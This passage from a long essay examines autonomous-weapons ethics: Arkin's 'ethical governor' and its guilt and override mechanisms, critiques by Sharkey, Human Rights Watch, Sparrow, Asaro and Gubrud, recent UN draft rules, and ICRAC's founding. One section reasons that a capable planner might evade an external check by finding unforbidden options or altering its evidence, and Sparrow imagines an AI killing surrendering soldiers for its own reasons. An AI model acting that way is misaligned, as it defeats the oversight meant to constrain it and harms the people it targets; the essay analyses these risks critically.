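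The governor records its evidence and checks the prohibitions. None applies, because the convoy is inside the mission's boundaries and is neither a hospital nor a cultural site. The governor then finds an obligation that does apply, which is to engage enemy convoys. It starts its weapon search with the GBU-12. From one release position, the bomb's 500-foot circle of damage would include the hospital, which is forbidden. From others, the bomb would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this value. Eventually the governor finds a position from which the bomb would destroy the convoy without damaging either building. Whoever is in the taxi may still die, but the table allows a low level of harm at necessity 2, so the governor permits the strike.

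A human commander might well have made the same decision. But the program tries weapons in order, starting with the most powerful, and stops at the first with an acceptable result, so it never evaluates the Hellfire. With a radius of 20 feet, the missile might have spared the taxi, but with a much smaller chance of stopping the convoy. Arkin wanted the procedure to follow Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely refrain from wanting them. The published procedure, however, stops looking for ways to reduce harm once it finds an acceptable option.

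The example also shows that the governor works only on what Sharkey called the easy proportionality problem. People had already answered the hard one, whether the target is worth the harm, by typing in the number 2 and the row of the table that goes with it.

In another demonstration, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Arkin based the scene on an Associated Press report from September 2006, in which American forces had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor made the same decision for a narrower reason, since its rule protects the site whether or not a funeral is taking place. That rule would not have stopped an attack on the same men if they had been walking to the burial along an open road in the kill zone.

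The scenarios all ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions, and no aircraft flew. They assumed that the target had been correctly identified, so no camera had to pick out a convoy. They show that the logic works as designed, but they can't show that a robot would obey the law better than soldiers, which was the hypothesis. Arkin himself called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" at the end of his 117-page report of 2007, quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

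### Guilt, signatures and overrides

The governor was one of four parts of Arkin's design. Another, ethical behavioural control, would shape each behaviour so that it never proposed an unlawful attack to begin with. Briggs compares this to not shovelling too much coal into the engine. Arkin described his ideas for ethical behavioural control as initial thoughts that needed more research.

The ethical adaptor works after the shot. It compares the damage that the robot expected with the damage it or its human colleagues observe, and if the difference passes a set limit, a number called guilt goes up by

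guilt = a × (β − θ)

In this formula β is a weighted sum of friendly deaths, non-combatant deaths and excess damage, and no longer stands for a behaviour. θ is a threshold fixed for each robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When guilt reaches its maximum, which was 100 in the demonstration, the robot loses the use of all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission, but it can still do reconnaissance. Criticism from its operators also raises its guilt, and only an operator's override can lower it during the mission.

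The arithmetic is odd in two ways. The factor a is smaller for more important missions, so the same civilian deaths produce less guilt. The robot's own check responds only to harm beyond what it had predicted, so if it had predicted the deaths of the people in the taxi, the adaptor would register no guilt.

The operator uses the responsibility advisor before the mission. They log in, choose a mission that a commander has approved, read and accept each obligation separately, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to accept responsibility. In the one test that Arkin and colleagues report, a member of the team played a naive user, and the program presented the right obligations and prohibitions. Typing a name may not settle who is to blame, which is a question for the critics who wrote about responsibility.

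Operators can also override the governor in either direction. A single operator can stop the robot from firing, at once and without explanation. Forcing it to fire against the governor's decision takes two people with separate codes, who must first read which rules they are about to break, and the system reports the act to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the option to force the robot to fire, so that the system can only err by not shooting.

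The warnings would also work for a weapon under direct human control. If the operator is about to break a rule, the machine identifies the rule and requires a second pull of the trigger. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because a veto on unlawful shots is useful whether a person or a machine proposes them, so civilians could have much of the governor's protection without autonomous weapons.

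### The missing eyes

The most damaging criticism concerns the statements the governor takes as input. One of them, TargetDiscriminated, is a single word in the code that stands for the whole problem of telling a fighter from a civilian. Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems that others have yet to develop. It cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or an old woman in a wheelchair from a tank. He complained that two defenders of autonomous weapons, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had cited Arkin as a roboticist working on distinction and proportionality, when Arkin had only suggested that machines would one day solve them.

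Sharkey also says the system has no inference engine, which is slightly too strong, since the prototype contained a simple one. Arkin agreed with Sharkey's main point. He and his colleagues explicitly assumed in their research that robots can identify targets accurately, and admitted that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about the future. Arkin expected better sensors, faster processing and networks of data to let robots outperform humans, and in 2013 he wrote that he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to this.

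Machine vision has since improved far more than Sharkey expected, so Arkin's assumption is more plausible than it was. But good average performance is not enough for the governor, because λ must also be low whenever the machine is likely to be wrong. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. A system that is confident but mistaken passes the threshold as easily as one that is right. Outdated intelligence, a reported cause of the Minab strike, would get past the governor in the same way.

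### The thermostat

Sharkey also objected to Arkin's language, which he thought was full of what McDermott had called "wishful mnemonics". When Arkin wrote that robots could be more "humane" than humans, he attributed the quality to the machines rather than to the way people might use them. Sharkey called such words Trojan horses because a reader who accepts that a robot can be "humane" will soon think of it as merciful and kind as well.

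To show the difference, Sharkey imagined a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating, so that elderly residents suffer hypothermia. A court makes the owner install a thermostat that keeps the rooms at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of wrongdoing if someone changed the setting. The people who had it installed made the moral decision. Guilt in the ethical adaptor works in much the same way, as a number that rises until the weapons switch off. Sharkey suggested that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. When Arkin argued that a robot that strictly obeys the law thereby shows compassion, Sharkey replied that his refrigerator was then compassionate too, since it had never stopped his children from taking food.

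Arkin's group had partly anticipated this. In a footnote to their overview, they explain that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" refers only to a variable. Elsewhere Arkin says that by autonomy he does not mean free will or moral agency. But a footnote does little to correct the impression given by a word in a title, and Sharkey was worried about politicians and generals, who would read the headlines. He could quote a 2012 report in which the Pentagon's own science advisers warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement.

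Sharkey seems right about the vocabulary, but Arkin's claim that an army using governed robots would kill fewer civilians than one using soldiers doesn't depend on it. The thermostat example doesn't refute that claim. It even supports it a little, because the care home's residents are warmer with the thermostat than they were when they relied on the owner's conscience. However, the governor has no reliable equivalent of the thermostat's thermometer.

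### Human Rights Watch

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which brought this argument to a wide public. The report summarises Arkin's governor fairly and calls it the most comprehensive design of its type. Human Rights Watch nevertheless doubted that any such mechanism could work and, like Sharkey, stressed the need to judge what people intend. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would understand the scene, but a robot might see someone running towards it and two others who are armed.

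Under the legal standard, proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's report denied that anyone could program the psychology behind such a judgement. It also argued, against Arkin, that although soldiers sometimes kill from fear or rage, sympathy also restrains them. A dictator who orders troops to fire on their own people has to worry that they will refuse, but would not have that worry with robots.

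Arkin replied in 2013 with *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He wrote that saying nobody can build such a system doesn't make it true, and that people might once have said the same of supersonic aircraft. He answered those who call war an inherently human endeavour by saying that atrocities are one too. He also reminded Human Rights Watch that it had found a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities because they spare civilians. If robots spared more civilians, the same reasoning would require using robots.

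Arkin's best argument is the analogy with precision weapons, but it holds only if the robots are better, which nobody had shown. Human Rights Watch had no proof of the opposite either. Its claim that a machine without emotions could never work out what a frightened mother intends is a prediction about engineering, presented as though it followed from the nature of machines. The dictator, however, is a problem even if the governor works perfectly, because whoever owns the robot also writes its constraints.

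### A moratorium instead of a ban

Arkin opposed the campaigners but did not reject a ban outright. In the 2013 essay he supported a call by the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions for a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. He was "not averse" to outlawing the weapons if international society saw fit, but he thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable, and recalled that a pope had banned the crossbow in 1139. He read existing law as already forbidding the use of any robot that could not distinguish civilians from combatants.

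Arkin was more specific in December 2015, in his half of a *Communications of the ACM* debate titled *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. He wanted the moratorium to last until states had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the humanitarian benefit was real. After that, he would allow the robots only on narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. He thought they should work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them, and only in wars between states, not against insurgents.

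This is close to what Sharkey had asked for in 2008, a ban until robots could comply with the law. Although Arkin and Sharkey started with opposite hopes, they would have supported nearly the same policy until Sharkey began calling for a permanent ban.

By restricting the robots to wars between states, Arkin answers much of what Sharkey and Human Rights Watch had said about fighters without uniforms. But the restriction also undercuts a good part of his case, because his figures on anger, torture and silence came from troops fighting insurgents in Iraq. If the robots stay out of such wars, soldiers like those in the survey will go on fighting them, and the robots won't protect the civilians Arkin most wanted to help.

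### Coding the law in 2025 and 2026

*Warfare* (2026) notes that it is still disputed whether machines can satisfy distinction and proportionality, now or ever. Meanwhile, researchers have kept trying to put the law into a form a machine can use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* turns the law into a test for language models and borrows a "non-combatant casualty value" from American doctrine, which is similar to the table in Arkin's prototype.

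The closest successor to Arkin's governor is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed in November 2026. It turns rules of engagement, targeting orders and the commander's intent into clauses that a computer executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. For some classes of attack, several officers each have a separate legal lock, and the system may use force only with approval from every lock. This spreads Arkin's single checkpoint over several people and machines, so one compromised component could not authorise an attack by itself. The extra locks are a good defence against tampering, but they don't help much if they all rely on the same wrong identification. The paper's example of a mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a sequel.

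### Restraint from outside

Arkin presented the formal part of his design in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, where some of the audience had a different idea of how to make a machine safe. His governor leaves the robot's goals unchanged. In the demonstrations, the controller proposes attacking every enemy it finds, and the governor checks each proposal and blocks the unethical ones. Writers on superintelligence such as Yudkowsky hoped instead to build a machine whose own goals were good, because they expected a machine smarter than its keepers to find a way around any outside check.

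Restraint from outside the controller had considerable advantages for a robot of 2009. Anyone could read the list of constraints, see which one had blocked an attack and correct it if it was wrong. The controller had no representation of the governor and could not deceive it.

When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the planner the constraint responsible so that the planner can look for another way to carry out the mission. This feedback would be more of a problem in a more capable machine. A simple planner would use it to approach from a different angle. A very good planner with the same goal would search for whatever the constraints had failed to forbid, and might find it easier to change the evidence than the attack. The robots Arkin had in mind could not do this, which helps explain why an add-on check seemed a reasonable start to him and a poor one to people thinking about superintelligence.

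## Responsibility, and whether a machine may decide to kill

Sharkey's case for a temporary ban would lapse if engineers built the robot Arkin hoped for, but other campaigners had objections that would still apply. Sparrow thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon did. Asaro thought a machine should not decide to kill a person, however good its decisions were. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who worked with them in ICRAC, agreed with Asaro's conclusion but did not believe existing law contained such a rule.

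### The robot that understood the surrender

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has made no mistake. It knows what the soldiers intend and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or in revenge for robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

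1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
2. Nobody can fairly blame the programmers for choices that a truly autonomous weapon makes for itself.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the commander, whose orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no one else to blame.
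6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004. No person can fairly be held responsible for the harm, because a machine made the decision.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that if nobody answers for killing people, we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because a court cannot prosecute war criminals it cannot identify. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

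He gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the buyer accepted that risk. And a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commander is the hardest case for Sparrow. When an artillery shell lands off target, armies hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Much of his argument depends on the weapon being able to choose otherwise, but he admits that the sense in which it "could" do so must remain "somewhat mysterious".

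One could dock a machine's wages or give it electric shocks, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so armies would have no reason to prefer it to a soldier.

Sparrow placed child soldiers in a grey zone between tools and moral persons. They decide enough for themselves that their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to bear the blame. He expected robots to enter this zone and stay there for the foreseeable future.

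Sparrow's robot is much more capable than the one Sharkey worried about, which shoots a girl because it cannot recognise an ice cream. Sparrow's robot recognises that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them anyway. It has something like beliefs and values, and can revise them. Sparrow took the idea of such a machine from writers such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to exceed human abilities within the century, though Sparrow himself doubted that a machine would ever become a moral person. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that the argument covers few robots, because the robot must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pain. No military robot of the time came close to that level of sophistication.

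An army could avoid the problem by requiring a human to approve every attack. When Sparrow wrote to the manager of the Future Combat Systems programme in 2002, the manager quickly assured him that this would happen. Sparrow expected the promise to last only until combat became too fast for human approval, or until an enemy learned to jam the radio link. He also noticed that approval might not be enough. If a computer labels the aircraft on a pilot's screen as friends or enemies, a pilot who decides to fire is relying on a decision the computer has already made.

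### Who could answer for it

Sparrow's conclusion is weaker than his premises suggest. An army could rule that the commanding officer is responsible for everything the weapon does, but it would then sometimes punish officers for acts they could not control. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

Most of Sparrow's critics think it is fair to blame the officer. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that choosing to activate the weapon, knowing it might make errors, is enough to make the officer blameworthy. Sparrow had considered almost the same reply. An officer who foresees that something may go wrong is responsible for taking the risk, but if the risk was tiny and the officer had good reason to take it, few people would call the result the officer's war crime.

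Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's analogy between robots and child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around Uganda and armed them, and nobody doubts that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is nearly competent is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. This argument seems right about Kony, and it badly weakens Sparrow's analogy. It works less well for a commander who sends out a thoroughly tested robot that rarely goes wrong, because that commander has not been negligent.

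Simpson and Müller accept that some killings by such a robot might be nobody's fault. They compare it with a bridge. The engineer must build the bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame, because making it stronger would have been a waste of money. In the same way, regulators might permit a robot that wrongly attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. In effect this rejects Sparrow's first premise. What matters to Simpson and Müller is whether the robot distributes risk fairly, which they test with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people face a risk of death, and a government can change it:

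| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Spare one half | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives but exposes a million people to five times their previous danger, and the government could not justify that to them. Sparing one half is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that using robots could be like the second case. If an army with robots poses less risk to civilians than an army of humans, and that risk is as low as the technology allows, the civilians have gained, even though the soldiers who stay at home have gained more.

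The weak point is *r*₁, which assumes the army would have fought the same war without robots. If robots make wars easier to start, as most of Arkin's respondents expected, then for some civilians the right comparison is between a war with robots and no war at all.

Champagne and Tonkens propose assigning responsibility in advance. A person of high military or political standing would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots did as one of the conditions of holding office. They do not endorse using the robots, but they think that consent would make the blame fair. Consent would remove the injustice to the officer, but it would not give the relatives what Sparrow says they deserve, because the person who signed might know no more than they do about why the robot bombed the column.

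Arkin's responsibility advisor, in which an operator accepts responsibility by typing a name, looks similar. Champagne and Tonkens object that his design only evades Sparrow's problem, since the robot isn't free to choose its own ends. The objection is philosophically fair, but the design is still a good solution for an army, because nobody needs a weapon that can choose its own ends.

Others deny that the grey zone exists. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues that if a weapon makes real decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, the people who designed, built and used it share the responsibility, as members of any large organisation do. He worries that talk of a gap will encourage these people to think they are not responsible. That worry is sensible, but children are a counterexample to his two options, because they make real decisions for which we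 do not hold them fully responsible.

Human soldiers also surprise their commanders, and often cannot explain why they acted as they did under stress. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that machines may improve accountability by recording the information they processed and the options they rejected. A court could use such records against a commander, but it could not try the machine as it could a soldier.

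### Responsibility in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers disagree about whether autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates one, and Wood's *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative* (2025) disputes both the claim that gaps are inevitable and the promise that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) restates the older view that when a machine, its developers and its operators share a decision, no single one of them can definitively be held responsible for it.

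*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) usefully divides the idea into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to others, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. A blank cheque fills only the first gap. The fourth can occur without an autonomous weapon. If the reports about the school in Minab are right, the strike there was a failure of prevention, whoever made the final decision.

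Diplomats have taken a more practical approach in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. It states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This settles who is liable, but not whether the liability is fair. Two other clauses answer Sparrow better. One prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The other requires states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, including by learning as it operates. These rules would exclude almost exactly the robot in his example, and an officer who used one anyway would be to blame for breaking them.

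In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes the clause on responsibility but insists that responsibility means little unless humans have meaningful control of the weapon. None of these rules is in force. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to continue the talks but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

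### Asaro's argument from human judgement

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates two questions that were conflated in the argument with Arkin: whether a machine could make lethal decisions acceptably well, and whether it should make them at all. He holds that a machine should not make them, even if it could do so acceptably well.

Asaro's legal argument begins with how soldiers apply the rules. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack, and the Red Cross has published guidelines on what counts. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. Whoever decides this has to understand the military situation, the likely consequences and the civilian's reasons. Asaro concludes that the law requires people to consider the lives at stake before they take them, in addition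 to deciding correctly. He finds this duty in both distinction and proportionality.

Asaro also argues from human rights. Everyone has a right to life, which a state may override only under limited conditions and never arbitrarily. Everyone also has a right to due process, which requires accountable people to examine the case and be open to the objection that a rule does not fit it. Asaro thinks a court run by software would violate this right even if it made fewer mistakes than judges, because human judgement is part of what makes a process just. He applies the same reasoning to war, where a commander may delegate the authority to use force to another responsible human but not to a machine. He concludes that a human must make an informed decision about each use of lethal force, and that killing without such a decision is arbitrary and an affront to human dignity.

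He argues that the person at the button needs training, information and time to think, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who has to approve targets in rapid succession may be "no better than an automaton". His standard is much stricter than just keeping a human in the loop, and the crew of the *Vincennes* would probably not have met it.

The comparison with a court is the weakest part of the argument. The law generally lets a rifleman shoot an enemy soldier because he is a combatant, without a hearing, an appeal or any inquiry into what he has done. Due process fits police work or the killing of a named suspect much better than it fits a battle. The fact that the law was written for humans also does not show that it requires them, since there was nobody else to write it for in 1949 and 1977.

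Asaro also supports his moral claim with a technical one, that human judgement exceeds any conceivable computational system. The moral claim doesn't depend on this, and including it makes his argument vulnerable to the same progress in AI that has weakened Sharkey's case.

### Mines, missiles and a better robot

An anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it. Nobody makes a specific, deliberate decision to kill that person, so a mine fits Asaro's definition of an autonomous weapon system. He calls mines a precursor of the robots he wants to ban. Mines are therefore wrong under his principle even where no civilian ever goes. Anyone who thinks mines are wrong only because they kill civilians will find this too strict.

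Sparrow said in 2007 that mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. But it is easy to blame the people who lay mines, so it is harder to see why nobody could blame the people who launch a robot. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) largely stopped relying on the responsibility argument. He suspected that it required a richer kind of autonomy than many of the weapons being designed would have. He also accepted that such weapons might distinguish targets reliably in restricted settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare.

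Sparrow turned instead to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. If the robot itself does the killing, no person stands in any relation to the victim. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it seems no worse than one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow admitted this and appealed instead to convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering but is wrong because it expresses contempt, and he thought that most people already see death by robot as expressing contempt too.

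The reply *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls his distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Convention is also a rather unreliable basis for a permanent ban, since people may get used to the robots. Even in Arkin's survey, only a narrow majority objected to robots killing in open warfare.

Missile defence is less of a problem for Asaro because his principle protects human lives, and an incoming missile carries no people. He lists anti-missile systems among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. But such a system may misidentify its target, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

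The hardest test is a robot that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Asaro answers that if a machine is so good at recognising civilians, it should advise a human who makes the decision. This weakens the case for autonomy, as did the option of fitting Arkin's governor to a weapon under human control. But a person might distrust good advice or take too long over it, so that the human and the machine together killed more civilians than the machine would have alone. Asaro would still insist on a human decision, even if more civilians died as a result, because he rejects any measure of performance that would let a machine replace a human.

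Sparrow is similarly strict. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. That is true of the soldier, but a government choosing which force to send is also deciding whether the third civilian lives. Sparrow replies that even if villagers said they preferred the robots, their consent would be worthless, because the attacker has made them choose between robots and something worse. Consent under such a threat cannot justify the attack, but it does show which danger the villagers would rather face. An attacker needs a very good reason to ignore that preference in the name of their dignity.

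### Gubrud's principle of human control

In 2012 Gubrud published a personal essay, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, which ICRAC hosted but did not endorse. He wanted a ban as much as Sharkey did, but thought the campaign's most popular argument could not support one. He wrote that if the trouble with robots is that they cannot meet the demands of distinction and proportionality, we should regulate them and go slowly until they can.

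The law does not require perfect judgement from humans, who also have to identify people in poor visibility, so it cannot require it from machines. Commanders have little objective basis for deciding what harm is excessive beyond examples and precedents, which a programmer could put in a database. Sending in a robot that can recognise armed people would probably also spare lives if the realistic alternative is dropping a 500-pound bomb on a building where civilians may be sheltering. Gubrud imagines a missile that diverts to open ground if it detects people near its target. Such a missile would be hard to object to on legal grounds, but a machine would still be deciding whether to kill.

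This criticism applies to Sharkey's later call for a permanent ban and to Asaro's claim that the ban is already implicit in the law. Gubrud thought the law could not have ruled out a danger that did not exist when it was written. He therefore declared a new principle, as ICRAC's Berlin Statement had done before him, that any use of violent force must be fully under human control and must begin only by human decision. At least one person must answer for each decision to use force against a particular target at a particular time and place. He rejected anything like a blank cheque as "a mere pretense of responsibility".

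The principle forbids machines to attack even other machines, so it excludes the compromise that John Canning had proposed. It also forbids them to *determine* a human's decision by narrowing the options, which could cover targeting software that gives an officer a short list.

Gubrud makes one exception, for systems that directly defend people against an immediate threat. Guns such as the Phalanx, which protects ships from incoming missiles, may have to fire before anyone has time to decide. Such a system would normally be switched off, and humans would supervise it continuously and be accountable for failing to intervene.

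The exception is reasonable, but it is awkward for a principle that also covers force against machines. Gubrud lets the machine decide because doing so saves lives, which was Arkin's reason too. Gubrud answers that every clear line has a grey zone around it and that the important thing is to draw the line somewhere. The principle is therefore partly a precaution against a gradual slide towards a future in which machines routinely decide on violence and people can no longer end a war by deciding to stop.

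The UN draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter on the talks, the chair moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That looks more like Gubrud's view than Asaro's, but in a 2026 United Nations transcript, Turkey insists that the words create no new legal standard. The draft requires human control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, a reason that neither man would find sufficient. A state could therefore argue that a robot able to comply by itself needs less human control.

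### How capable each machine must be

The arguments assume very different machines, and progress in AI affects them differently.

| Argument | Machine it assumes | Effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's three lacks | One that cannot reliably recognise a civilian | Weakens it |
| Sparrow on responsibility | One that forms its own aims but cannot suffer | Strengthens it, unless the machine becomes a moral person |
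| Asaro on human judgement | Any machine that starts an attack, even a mine | None in principle |
| Gubrud on human control | Any machine that starts or determines violence | None in principle, but it makes the future he fears more likely |

Only Sparrow's argument requires a machine with something like a mind of its own. Gubrud's principle would apply even to a very simple machine, but he defended it by describing large military systems that take over more and more decisions until people can no longer control them. He knew this would remind his readers of Skynet, the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and did not think the comparison was foolish.

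## Arms control and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro wrote mostly about what robots might do to the people they encounter. Jürgen Altmann, the physicist among ICRAC's founders, was more concerned with how robots would affect relations between states. Even if robots obeyed the law perfectly and an officer was accountable for every attack, using them might still make wars more frequent and harder to stop. Altmann's remedy was preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon by agreement before armies deploy it widely.

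### Limiting a weapon before it spreads

Arms control usually comes late. By the time governments negotiate, their armed forces have bought the weapon, trained with it and planned around it, so each side has to give up something it relies on. Acting early is easier. The usual precedent is a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the UN talks, describes it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

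People who act early have little evidence to go on. Campaigners against landmines could point to thousands of people who had lost their legs. Anyone who wants to limit a weapon that barely exists has to predict what it will do, judge whether it will make war more likely, and design limits that inspectors could check. Altmann had already tried this for military nanotechnology in a 2006 book. By 2009 the American plans for armed robots were detailed enough to analyse, and the armed forces had carried out very little of them.

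His case starts with the decision to go to war. A government that can send machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to explain to its voters, so it may use force over disputes it would otherwise have settled or ignored. This applies to remote-controlled drones as much as to autonomous ones, and Altmann and colleagues say explicitly that both endanger peace and stability. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the wars a government would have avoided if it had needed to risk its soldiers. Piloted aircraft can also reduce the risk to the attacker, as they did when NATO fought over Kosovo from 15,000 feet.

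Autonomy matters more to his argument about arms races. Suppose two rival states both require a human to approve every shot, which takes a few seconds. If one drops the requirement, its weapons will fire first whenever the two sides meet, so the other has a strong reason to drop it too. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage or can easily stop its weapons. Both governments may foresee this and still drop the requirement, because neither can count on the other's restraint. An agreement would let both keep human approval, as they would prefer, provided that each could check that the other was complying.

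Altmann also feared crises that move faster than people can think. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had some time to question their computers, though very little. If two autonomous forces faced each other across a border, a false alarm could cause one to fire, and the other would then respond to real shots. Leaders on both sides might learn of the fighting only after it had started. Weapons that can strike without warning also make it tempting to attack first, since the side that waits may lose the means to respond.

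### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London and one of ICRAC's experts on AI, gives a harmless example of escalation between machines in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. In April 2011, two programs that set prices for rival sellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other until *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print scholarly book by Peter Lawrence, was priced at $23,698,655.93.

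Very simple rules can drive a price into the millions. Suppose one program always charges 0.99 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other always charges 1.27 times its rival's price. Each round of adjustments multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so a $100 book passes $23 million after 54 rounds. If the more expensive seller used 1.01 instead of 1.27, the product would be just under 1 and the price would slowly fall. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but whether the price keeps rising depends on both rules, and neither seller knows the other's.

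Armies would have the same difficulty. A state can test its own robots thoroughly, but it can't test them against an enemy's, because the enemy won't share its software. Bishop feared that "artificial stupidity" of this kind might turn a minor border incident in Korea into a nuclear confrontation.

The analogy fails in several ways, though. A price can rise without limit, whereas guns run out of ammunition and drones run out of fuel. A skirmish between border robots cannot grow by a quarter every round until it becomes a nuclear war. It could escalate that far only through the decisions of people who believed they were under attack and had little time to find out why. That could certainly happen, but frightened leaders don't follow a fixed rule as pricing programs do. Armies also watch their borders much more closely than booksellers watch the price of an old book.

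In other ways the comparison understates the danger. Nobody had to pay $23 million, and the seller could correct the price, but the deaths of soldiers killed by mistake cannot be reversed, and they give both governments a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but two hostile armies have no such authority above them.

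The real robots in Bishop's Korean example fit his argument badly. South Korea put machine-gun robots along the border in 2010, but according to the newspaper report he quotes, people in a nearby command centre operated them. His scenario requires North Korea to build similar robots and both sides to remove the operators. The book-price example shows how two sensible rules can combine badly, but not how likely this is in a war.

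### Sheffield, September 2009

Altmann and colleagues recall discovering from one another's papers that they were all concerned about military plans for armed unmanned systems, especially autonomous ones. When the four founders later met in Sheffield, they did not agree on everything, but they all felt that something had to be done.

The new committee's demand was modest. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) calls on the international community to start discussing an arms control regime urgently, and proposes five subjects for the discussion:

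- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, since machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people;
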